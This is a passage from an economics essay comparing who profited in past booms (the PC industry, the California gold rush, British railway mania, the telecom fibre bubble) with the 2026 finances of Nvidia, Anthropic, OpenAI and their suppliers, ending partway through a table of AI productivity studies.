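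HP turned about 17 cents of each dollar of gross profit into operating profit, compared with 43 cents at Microsoft and 52 cents at Intel. If those proportions applied to this notebook, HP earned about $57 on it, and Microsoft and Intel together earned roughly $90 to $110. The estimate for HP is probably too high, since its company-wide figures include its profitable printer business.

Comparison with Apple's iPod suggests that control of the standard mattered more than the type of product. The two devices used many of the same kinds of suppliers, but Apple wrote the iPod's software, controlled how other products connected to it, and made suppliers compete for each new model. Apple kept 36 percent of the $224 wholesale price as gross profit, and its operating margin was 11.8 percent, about three times HP's. The hard drive made up half of the iPod's factory cost, yet its maker, Toshiba, had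 an operating margin of only 3.8 percent. PortalPlayer, whose controller chip cost $4.94, had a margin of 20.4 percent, but Apple later replaced it.

Apple could replace PortalPlayer, but HP could not replace Microsoft because programs written for Windows would not run on another system. This gave Microsoft a strong network effect through software developers. Compaq, HP, Dell and other PC makers sold machines that ran the same programs, so buyers could easily switch between them. Like the sole chipmaker in the translation example, Microsoft was therefore a bottleneck whose customers had to compete with one another.

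Buyers gained a great deal. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that computer prices, adjusted for quality, were falling by about 25 percent a year in the late 1990s. At that rate, computing power that cost $1,189 would cost about $280 five years later. Americans spent about 1.4 percent of national income on computer hardware in 1997, so falling prices alone gave them extra computing worth about 0.3 percent of national income each year, and those gains accumulated. Microsoft and Intel could be among the world's most profitable companies while keeping only a modest part of the value that computers created. Nordhaus calculated that investors in the dot-com years priced a whole sector as if it would have that kind of success.

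No supplier in the electrical industry held quite the position that Microsoft and Intel held in computers. General Electric and Westinghouse controlled many patents, but patents expire, and a lathe could run on one company's motor or another's. State commissions limited what utilities could charge. Nobody regulated the price of Windows, and its hold on customers grew stronger as more programs became available for it. Microsoft and Intel had held their positions for more than fifteen years when Dedrick and colleagues studied the notebook.

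Microsoft and Intel both did worse in markets where the standard changed. Phones ran on other operating systems and mostly on chips of a different design, and in 2020 Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its own computers. Intel's profits eventually collapsed. Microsoft continued to dominate office computers, and by then it had also become one of the largest sellers of cloud computing.

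## Gold, railways and fibre: when selling the tools pays

Microsoft and Intel sold the tools of the computer boom and earned exceptional profits for decades because their customers could not easily leave the standard they controlled. Most suppliers in a boom have no such control. The advice to sell shovels in a gold rush implies that these suppliers will do well anyway, and California after 1848 is a natural test of that claim.

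### Miners and everyone else

James Marshall found gold near the American River in January 1848. By the end of 1850, probably about 3 percent of American-born men aged 20 to 40 were in California (Clay and Wright, 2012, *Gold Rush Legacy*). The federal government owned the land but charged nothing for the gold, so anyone could dig. Miners raced one another to a few rich deposits. Local rules let a man keep a claim only while he worked it. Most claims were poor, so miners usually dug just long enough to judge a site and then moved on.

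Free entry is enough to keep the average miner from getting rich. Suppose a district yields $10 million of gold a year, and a man could earn $500 a year at home. Men will keep coming as long as the average find is above $500, until there are 20,000 miners. On average they then earn no more than they would have at home, although a few make fortunes. If shovels cost more, fewer men would come, but the average miner would still earn about $500 after paying for them.

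Clay and Jones (2008), in *Migrating to Riches*, found roughly this pattern. They combined records of people in California from the 1850 and 1852 censuses with a national sample from the 1850 census to see who had migrated and how they had fared. The economic gains were generally small or zero for miners, but large for people who did other work.

Those other people included carpenters, clerks and lawyers as well as shopkeepers, so the result is better evidence for staying out of the mines than for selling tools. Many of them were selling their labour when it was scarce. *Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (Margo, 2000) uses army records of civilians working at Californian forts. It finds that, after adjusting for prices, common labourers' pay rose about sevenfold between early 1848 and 1849, and clerks' pay almost tripled. Pay fell sharply in 1852 as migrants kept arriving, though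 it stayed well above its old level. Local services were so expensive that, according to one story Margo repeats, people sent their washing to Hawaii or China by clipper ship.

Goods were scarce too. In 1849 an egg cost $1 and a pair of boots $100, according to an 1855 city history reproduced in FoundSF's *Monetary Crisis 1850 and Oversupply Crisis of 1851*. Small tacks sold for $5 to $10 an ounce because builders needed them to fix muslin to wooden partitions. A shopkeeper who already had stock in California was almost certain to make money.

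### The legends of Brannan and Strauss

Samuel Brannan was one such shopkeeper. According to PBS, he opened his store at Sutter's Fort in autumn 1847, a few months before anyone found gold nearby, so he owed his position partly to luck. Maritime Heritage Project's *VIPs, San Francisco 1800s* puts the store's average sales in 1848 and 1849 at $150,000 a month.

Brannan advertised the gold and probably hurried the rush along. In the popular story, he started it by walking through San Francisco with a bottle of gold, shouting about the discovery, but this probably did not spread the news, according to RealClearHistory's *Samuel Brannan* (2018). Another newspaper had reported the find in March, about two months before the date PBS gives for the walk, and Margo notes that teamsters and travellers were already carrying the news to the settlements.

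Brannan's former church, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, calls him at times "the richest man in California." Much of his fortune depended on the boom that had created it. FoundSF's *Samuel Brannan* says he had bought heavily into land and was overextended when its value fell. A divorce in 1870 took half of what he had, and he died poor in 1889.

Levi Strauss did keep his fortune, but he has little to do with the shovel-selling story. His company long claimed that he arrived in 1850, noticed that miners' trousers kept ripping, and made a pair from tent canvas. True West calls this "pure fabrication." Strauss came in 1853 to open a western branch of his family's wholesale business in cloth and clothing. According to Levi Strauss & Co.'s *Author Lynn Downey looks back at Levi* (2017), some of the myths about the firm came from its own advertising.

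Jacob Davis, a tailor in Reno, Nevada, strengthened the famous trousers with metal rivets. He could not afford to file for a patent, so he turned to Strauss (Smithsonian Magazine, *The Origin of Blue Jeans*). They received the patent in 1873 (Lehigh University, *Levi Strauss*), 21 years after California's gold output peaked. Strauss had the money and established business that Davis lacked, so their partnership is a better example of Teece's complementary assets than of quick profits from a gold rush.

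### The merchants who failed

The high prices of 1849 did not last. An order took six to eight weeks to reach the East by way of Panama, and the goods took another three to eight months to sail around Cape Horn. Suppose California buys 5,000 pairs of boots a month. When the price jumps to $100, twenty merchants each order 5,000 pairs, unaware of the others' orders. Some months later 100,000 pairs arrive, enough for twenty months, and the merchants have to sell them for whatever they can get.

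By the spring of 1850, San Franciscans were using chests of tobacco to pave the streets. Some captains dumped their cargoes on the beach, according to *Trade with California in the Fifties*. The 1855 history reports that the public gained from the low prices, and that shippers elsewhere bore most of the losses because the city's merchants generally sold on commission.

Senkewicz (1979) found that the market was oversupplied almost continuously until 1856, except for parts of 1852 and 1853 (*The Inflation of an Overdone Business*). In July 1853 the importers Grogan and Lent urged a supplier in Chile to send flour quickly, because they expected its price to rise from $18 to $24. Two weeks later, Grogan complained to the same supplier that business was dull and blamed overstocking. Groups of importers agreed to hold back flour or coffee until the price rose, but these agreements generally collapsed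 because the weaker firms had to sell in time to send their suppliers cash on the steamer that left for the East every two weeks.

San Francisco merchants were failing in 1855 while miners were still producing plenty of gold. PCGS's *The History of United States Coinage As Illustrated by the Garrett Collection* counts 77 bankruptcies in the city in 1854 and 197 in 1855, when those bankrupt owed more than $8 million. Several banks closed in February 1855. The city shipped more than $45 million of gold that year, according to an 1856 directory on SFgenealogy.

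Selling supplies can look like a safe business because few people remember the firms that failed. Edward Hosmer, who came from upstate New York with a cargo of goods, told his parents in 1849 that Hosmer and Co. was among the best firms in the city, but it left no famous brand. Suppose a hundred merchants each invest $10,000. Ninety lose everything, and ten end up with $80,000 each. Those ten have multiplied their money by eight, but the group has lost a fifth of its investment.

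Clay and Jones found large gains for nonminers, but the latest census they use is from 1852, one of the few years when San Francisco's merchants were doing fairly well. Those gains may have been smaller by 1855.

### Railways

Investors in Britain's railways had very different results in the 1830s and 1840s. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, shows that those who bought into the speculative boom of the 1830s made a profit. The mania of the 1840s was larger, and individual investors provided almost all the money. Odlyzko estimates that total spending, relative to the size of the economy, was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the modern United States. At the peak in 1847, the railways had about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers.

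| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) | Revenue as a share of construction cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | 3,470 | 9.9 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 2,870 | 9.1 |
| 1849 | 5,996 | 2,100 | 6.0 |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 2,220 | 6.3 |

Total railway revenue rose by about 74 percent between 1845 and 1851, but the network grew to 2.7 times its earlier length. If operating costs were two fifths of revenue, the return on investment fell from about 6 percent to under 4 percent. Railway shares lost 64 percent of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

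Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) argues that they had trustworthy figures showing there would not be enough demand. Others think that dividends, growth and risk can explain the share prices without a bubble. Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* found that very few investors were naive. Railway insiders had invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors, so the losses were not simply a transfer from the public to the promoters. Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) found that investors predicted dividends well in the short term but not further ahead.

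Railway companies made the boom bigger by selling shares for a small deposit and collecting the rest later. Suppose a £20 share requires a £2 deposit. An investor with £20 can buy a share in each of ten companies, promising to pay another £180 later, and all ten can start work. When the companies ask for the rest, the investor has to sell some shares to pay for the others, and so do other investors in the same position. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that these part-paid shares let many schemes raise money at the same time, and that the later payments pushed prices down.

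Landowners, lawyers and contractors collected much of this money while the lines were still being built. Suppliers who accepted shares instead of cash took the same risk as the investors. Samuel Morton Peto, one of the largest contractors, did this in a later boom and went bankrupt in 1866.

Customers benefited from the railways however shareholders fared. In one of the best-known estimates of their gain, the economic historian Robert Fogel calculated in 1964 how much more it would have cost to move the United States' 1890 farm goods by water and wagon. This "social saving" was a little under 3 percent of national income. It measures what shippers saved after paying the railways' charges, much like the law firms' $20 million in the drafting-tool example.

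In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck measured how much farmland rose in value when railways gave a county cheaper access to markets. They estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by about 60 percent, an annual loss equal to about 3.2 percent of national income. Landowners received most of this gain because workers could move to counties with better pay, while land could not move. The landowners had not built the railways, and most had not invested in them.

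### Fibre and the loans behind it

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to new competitors, and companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, told audiences that traffic was doubling every hundred days. At that rate it would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic was actually doubling roughly once a year, or growing eightfold in three years. Better equipment also let each fibre carry many more signals, which further reduced the need for new cable.

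Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker spun off from AT&T, lent money to its customers so they could keep buying from it. By 2000 it had committed about $8 billion to customer loans and loan guarantees. Nortel of Canada and Cisco, which makes internet routers, also lent to customers.

Suppose Lucent sells a new telephone company $100 million of equipment that cost $60 million to make, and lends the customer the full price. Lucent records a gross profit of $40 million but has received no cash. If the customer fails and Lucent recovers $20 million of the loan, it loses $40 million on the sale.

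Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. A court later ordered Lucent to give back $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before failing. Lucent's sales fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001, largely because it wrote down companies it had bought with its own expensive shares, and went bankrupt in 2009. Cisco survived and stayed very profitable, but its share price did not return to its March 2000 peak until late 2025.

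Odlyzko estimates that about $100 billion was wasted on long-distance fibre in the United States. But most of the cable was usable, and after the crash new owners could buy it for much less than it had cost. Global Crossing, whose assets had a book value of about $22 billion, agreed to sell 61.5 percent of itself for $250 million. Google was looking for unused fibre by 2005, and services such as YouTube grew on networks whose original investors had lost their money.

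Fibre and railway lines last for decades, so excess capacity was still usable when demand grew. AI chips lose their value within a few years. If investors in AI build too much, later users will inherit the buildings and power connections, but most of the chips will be out of date.

### When the supplier profits

Suppliers did well in these booms while demand grew faster than capacity. San Francisco's merchants lost that advantage by 1850, two years before gold output peaked. How long the advantage lasts depends mainly on how quickly competitors can enter the market. A rival merchant could do so with a cargo in less than a year, while a company competing with a leading chip maker may need many years and a large network of programmers already using its own products.

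Sellers' profits also depend on where the buyers' money comes from. Buyers spending savings or investors' money can overpay for tools until it runs out, while those paying out of what the tools earn cannot overpay for long. Margo cites fares of $100 to $300 for the route through Panama, similar costs for the overland journey, and 80,000 to 90,000 migrants a year in 1849 and 1850. At $200 each, they spent about $17 million a year to reach California, before they had found any gold. Shipping companies and outfitters could profit from that spending even if the migrants never found enough gold to recover it.

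The seller must also be paid before the buyer learns whether the purchase was worthwhile. A miner paid for a shovel before he knew whether his claim was any good. Lucent gave up this advantage when it lent its customers the money to buy its equipment. Nvidia takes a similar risk when it invests in companies that buy its chips, although as an investor it can also share in their success.

Slow entry by competitors protects a supplier's prices, but its orders still collapse at once when investors stop financing its customers. This happened in 2001 to makers of telephone equipment, including those whose products were hard to copy.

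### A fixed prize and new value

The gold rush analogy fits AI least well in what buyers do with the tools. A miner who found a nugget left one fewer for everyone else, and because gold was money, digging up more of it also raised prices. If AI saves a translation agency $90 a document, the saving does not use up anything that another agency needs.

Miners and adopters can both end up with little profit, but for different reasons. Too many miners compete for the same gold, and much of the time and savings they spend is wasted. Adopters' profits may be low only because competition has passed the gain on to their customers.

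Labs racing for the lead resemble miners more than adopters do, and much of their spending may go to chip suppliers, in line with the saying. But even a lab that loses the race may have built a useful model.

Even the California gold rush created wealth beyond the state's gold. Clay and Wright describe how prospectors took their skills to other states and found silver in Nevada and copper in Montana. By the 1890s the West's copper, lead and zinc were worth more than its gold and silver. Hydraulic miners needed strong hoses, so San Francisco firms began making leather ones in 1857 and were soon selling them to fire departments around the world.

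## What the accounts of AI companies show

Nvidia now sells goods that AI companies want and few others can supply, as San Francisco's merchants briefly did for gold prospectors in 1849. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, its operating margin was 67 percent, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Microsoft and Intel, the two big winners from the personal computer, had operating margins of 37 and 31 percent in the mid-2000s.

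Nvidia's suppliers also have high profit margins. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's operating margin was 54 percent and that of the memory maker SK Hynix was 58 percent. Memory used to be less profitable. Samsung's operating margin was 9.4 percent when researchers took apart the HP notebook, and SK Hynix made an operating loss as recently as 2023.

Part of the memory makers' gain comes from people who never use AI, because phones and laptops need memory too. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026, the market researcher IDC said that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity. It expected the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and personal computers to fall by about 14 percent.

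Cloud companies buy most of this equipment, and forecasters expected the four largest to invest about $665 billion in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of their biggest customers.

### What the labs earn

A company has to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic published one on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, so we know far more about its finances than about OpenAI's.

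Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which implies a gross margin of about 85 percent. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million, mainly because developing new models costs much more than running existing ones.

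Reports differ on how much Anthropic spent on compute. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research, which would bring the total to $12.1 billion. But Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts all compute and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9 billion. The quarterly figures support Zinner. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone, which would leave $3.4 billion of Zinner's total for the much smaller first quarter. The most likely explanation is that Kahn's $9.7 billion was Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay. In that case, research used roughly $6.6 billion of compute, nearly three times as much as customers did.

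How profitable Anthropic looks depends on how we treat that research. If the resulting models will earn money for years, the research is an investment, and the underlying business is very profitable. If Anthropic has to keep spending at this rate just to keep its customers, the research is a running cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead closes at 50 to 70 percent a year, which suggests that much of the research is a running cost.

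Anthropic's net loss for the half year was $80.7 billion, but this is a poor measure of how the business performed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed its lenders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment.

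The table compares the latest quarter for the two labs and Nvidia. Adjusted results leave out some costs, such as employees' pay in shares.

| $ billion | Nvidia (Aug–Oct 2026) | Anthropic (Jul–Sep 2026) | OpenAI (Jul–Sep 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 17.0 | about 10 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 20% | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating result | +77.5 | −0.6 | not public |
| Adjusted operating result | not comparable | +2.5 | −10.9 |

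Nvidia's revenue rose by $19.6 billion from one quarter to the next, which is more than Anthropic's entire revenue for the quarter.

Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15 percent, above the 11 percent it had previewed to investors in October but down from 19 percent in the second quarter. In its amended prospectus, the company blamed its operating loss mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity and $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than the same capacity under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If long contracts would have cost a third less, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion by using them and made an operating profit. Suppliers with spare capacity during the shortage earned that premium.

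OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion while revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. In the $10 billion quarter, OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar its customers paid, and investors covered the other $1.09.

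The two labs also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic counts $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI, for some of these sales, counts only the $80 it receives. Anthropic's lead would be smaller under OpenAI's method, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

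### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Labs reserve computing capacity years ahead because data centres take a long time to build. Press reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $276 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they count different things.

The newest total for Anthropic's commitments is $900.9 billion, from the amendment of 10 November. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes it as purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. At the other extreme, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their capacity. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds up the contracts with each partner named in the first prospectus.

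| Total ($ billion) | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 276 | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| 475 or more | Kahn | Cloud computing from all major partners, including SpaceX |
| 542–567 | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| 630 | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
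| up to 750 | Kahn | Cloud computing plus leases of chips |
| about 800 | Parekh | Compute commitments to each named partner |
| 895 | Rijo | All purchases and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| 901 | EconoTimes | The same, updated on 10 November |

Anthropic may not have to pay all of this money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $214 billion of the $895 billion is for deals that Anthropic can end or that will start only if certain conditions are met, which leaves roughly $680 billion. However, the $895 billion excludes deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

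Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It then owes an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

OpenAI has promised to spend on the same scale. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of contracts, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This is an upper limit, because for some deals it includes the most that OpenAI could buy. Outsiders also don't know how many of the deals OpenAI could cancel.

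### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

At the end of June 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, a small fraction of what Anthropic owes its suppliers. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Suppose a lab earns $100 billion a year, owes $70 billion for compute under contract, and spends $20 billion on everything else. Its profit is $10 billion. If customers spend 20 percent less and the compute bill stays the same, the lab loses $10 billion. If the bill could shrink in proportion to sales, the lab would still make $4 billion. The contracts also magnify gains, since profit would triple if sales rose 20 percent and the existing capacity could handle the increase.

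The lab takes this risk partly because it would otherwise have to rent compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that buying too little compute sends customers to competitors, while buying too much may leave a company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its range of forecasts. The company is also trying to lock in customers by offering lower prices in return for minimum spending over several years.

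A contract that is easy to end is also risky for the buyer, because the seller can end it too. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX agreed in May to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave if demand fell, but SpaceX, which trains its own models, could also take the capacity back when Anthropic most needed it.

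Fixed contracts move the risk of weak demand from suppliers to the lab's shareholders, but only while the lab can pay. If the lab went bankrupt, its suppliers would be left with empty data centres and a claim on its remaining assets.

### Following one dollar

The accounts allow a rough estimate of where a customer's dollar goes. By Parekh's calculation, Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026, down from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025. It kept about 8 cents as operating profit. The other 44 cents paid for staff, sales and other expenses, probably including the marketplaces' fees.

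Suppose the 48 cents goes to a cloud company that keeps a fifth of it, or about 10 cents, as operating profit and spends 6 cents on power and staff. That leaves 32 cents to pay for the data centre. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, so Nvidia would receive 26 cents if it supplied all the equipment. The last row assumes that TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers keep a little under half of what Nvidia pays them.

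| Cents per dollar | Receives | Pays to the next row | Other costs | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 100 | 48 | 44 | 8 |
| Cloud company | 48 | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| Nvidia | 26 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Nvidia's suppliers | 7 | – | 4 | 3 |

On these assumptions, Nvidia makes about twice as much from the customer's dollar as the lab does. The ranking is fairly robust, since the cloud company would need to keep about a third of its 48 cents to earn more than Nvidia.

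The figures in the table would be different for the computing that Anthropic runs on chips designed by Google or Amazon. Google works with Broadcom, another chip designer, and neither company publishes what it earns on each chip. Designing their own chips is one way for the cloud companies to get around a bottleneck, because they keep some of the 17 cents that would otherwise go to Nvidia.

Customers provide less than half of the money going into OpenAI. If compute made up the same share of OpenAI's costs as it does of Anthropic's, OpenAI would spend about $1.10 on compute for each dollar it received from customers.

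### How much of Nvidia's profit do users pay for?

Anthropic and OpenAI together received about $27 billion from customers in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's sales to data centres over almost the same period were $107.6 billion. All the money the two labs received would have paid for only about a quarter of those sales.

A fairer comparison counts only the 26 cents of each dollar that pays for equipment, as shown in the table. At that rate, the two labs' customers paid for about $7 billion of equipment, or less than 7 percent of Nvidia's data centre sales. Even if other firms' sales of AI services were three times those of the two labs combined, users would have paid for only about $28 billion of equipment.

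This estimate leaves out uses of AI that nobody bills for, such as choosing which advertisements to show on Facebook. It also compares spending on equipment that will last several years with what users paid in three months, and a growing industry buys equipment before it earns the money back. But the gap is too large for these factors to explain fully. Most of the money Nvidia received came from the profits of the cloud companies' older businesses, from lenders and from people who bought shares in AI companies.

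Reported profits across the industry look best while spending is growing fastest, because chip sellers record revenue immediately and buyers spread the cost over several years. Suppose a cloud company buys $30 billion of chips from Nvidia and expects them to last five years. Nvidia immediately reports $30 billion of revenue and about $20 billion of operating profit, while the cloud company reports a cost of only $6 billion a year. In the first year the two companies together appear to have made $14 billion, even if no user has paid anything. The cloud company records the remaining $24 billion of cost over the next four years, which is a problem only if the chips sit idle or earn less than expected.

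Nvidia's profit is real, and the company paid shareholders $28.1 billion in cash in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks. But that profit reflects both how much people use AI today and how much more chip buyers expect people to use it over the next few years, and the two are hard to separate.

Anthropic, however, had raised about $141 billion by the middle of 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In effect, its customers had paid for nearly all of the computing it had used. Investors pay a larger share of OpenAI's bills.

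### Suppliers who fund their customers

Some of the money that AI labs spend on chips and computing comes from their suppliers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares on the same day, at the same price. All seven supply chips, memory or computing capacity for AI.

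Suppose Nvidia buys $1 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia now owns part of the lab and has $250 million less cash, which is what the chips cost to make. Its accounts show a gross profit of $750 million. If the lab fails, Nvidia has lost only the $250 million, but the profit it reported depended entirely on the shares being worth something. Lucent took a similar risk when it lent money to telephone companies, but Nvidia loses less on each failed customer because its margin is much higher.

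The sums are large, but they do not account for most of the boom. Even if Anthropic sent all $26 billion to Nvidia, that would be less than 25% of Nvidia's revenue for one quarter. Public investors put in more than three times as much as the suppliers did.

A less visible arrangement is Broadcom's agreement to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash for chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt rather than paid. A note for $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom can report a sale now, years before it finds out whether Anthropic will pay.

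Forkast describes a further $71 billion of borrowing that does not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. Investment firms including Apollo and Blackstone set up separate companies that borrow money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. For about $30 billion of the debt, Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' later value, so those lenders rely more on Broadcom's finances than on Anthropic's.

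Outsiders cannot add all of this up. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its partners had told American regulators during the year. It found eighteen relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

### Falling prices and close rivals

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Prices have also kept falling among the best models. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

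Labs' revenue has grown despite price cuts, because customers use more and keep moving to newer models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new versions and discounts for large customers took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Competition therefore reduced Anthropic's growth that quarter by about a tenth, though the company warns that it may have to cut prices further. OpenAI told its investors that price cuts, new models and a push into AI agents had helped its revenue recover.

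Open-weight models limit what labs can charge. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models that labs sell to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

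In the translation example, the open-weight model capped the frontier lab's share at $20 a document. With a lag of three months, a customer who does not need the latest model can soon switch to a free one. The gap may be larger in practice than on benchmarks, though, because developers can train a model to do well on a known test.

Anthropic's gross margin seems to contradict this. A company whose customers can easily switch to something almost as good should not be able to charge about seven times what it costs to serve them. There are at least three possible reasons. Customers may care a great deal about having the best model, especially for programming. Switching may be harder than it seems. Or the shortage of compute may be holding prices up, because rivals with cheaper models cannot serve everyone who wants them. The high price of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that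 the shortage matters, and it is the only one of the three that would end when enough data centres open. Fixed contracts will bring a lot of new capacity into use in the coming years, and Anthropic will be paying for its share whether or not prices fall.

### The fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. The main index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq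 was slightly below its 5 November level.

Nvidia announced its record quarter on 17 November, in the middle of this fall in share prices. Its shares could fall despite record results because their price depends on chips that Nvidia has yet to sell, while the accounts cover chips already sold. The fall meant that investors had become less sure how much of the future gain chip makers would keep, or how long others would go on lending and investing to pay for the chips, not that people were using AI less. If cloud companies and labs found it harder to raise money, orders for chips could drop while the number of people using AI kept rising, as happened to makers of telecoms equipment in 2001.

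Anthropic went public during the same weeks. In October, observers had expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that the final price was above the company's proposed range and valued it at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day of trading, 19 November, while American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors were still buying shares in an AI lab while they were selling shares in chip makers.

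At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a company that never grew would have to earn $105 billion a year to give investors a 7 percent annual return. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out some real costs, was about $10 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter. If the company eventually kept 30 percent of its revenue as profit, it would need $350 billion of revenue a year to earn $105 billion, about five times its present rate. Buyers of its shares therefore expect both much higher revenue and a much higher profit margin.

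## What studies of AI adopters show

Buyers of Anthropic's shares expect its customers to pay several times as much as they do now. Customers will do that only if AI is worth more to them than it costs. Researchers have looked for this benefit in experiments on workers, surveys of firms, national statistics and surveys of consumers, and have found large benefits in some and very small ones in others.

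### Experiments on workers

In a typical experiment, researchers give an AI tool to randomly chosen participants and compare them with the rest. This is the best way to learn how the tool affects a particular task. But the price of the work and the number of workers stay fixed during the experiment, so it cannot show who would keep the gain.

The International Center for Law & Economics reviews studies by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, by Cui and colleagues, by Schwarcz and colleagues, and by Merali. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran a smaller trial in 2025.

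| Study | People and task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) | Customer-support staff at a large US company | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Cui and colleagues (2025) | Nearly 5,000 software developers in their normal jobs | 26% more tasks finished per week |
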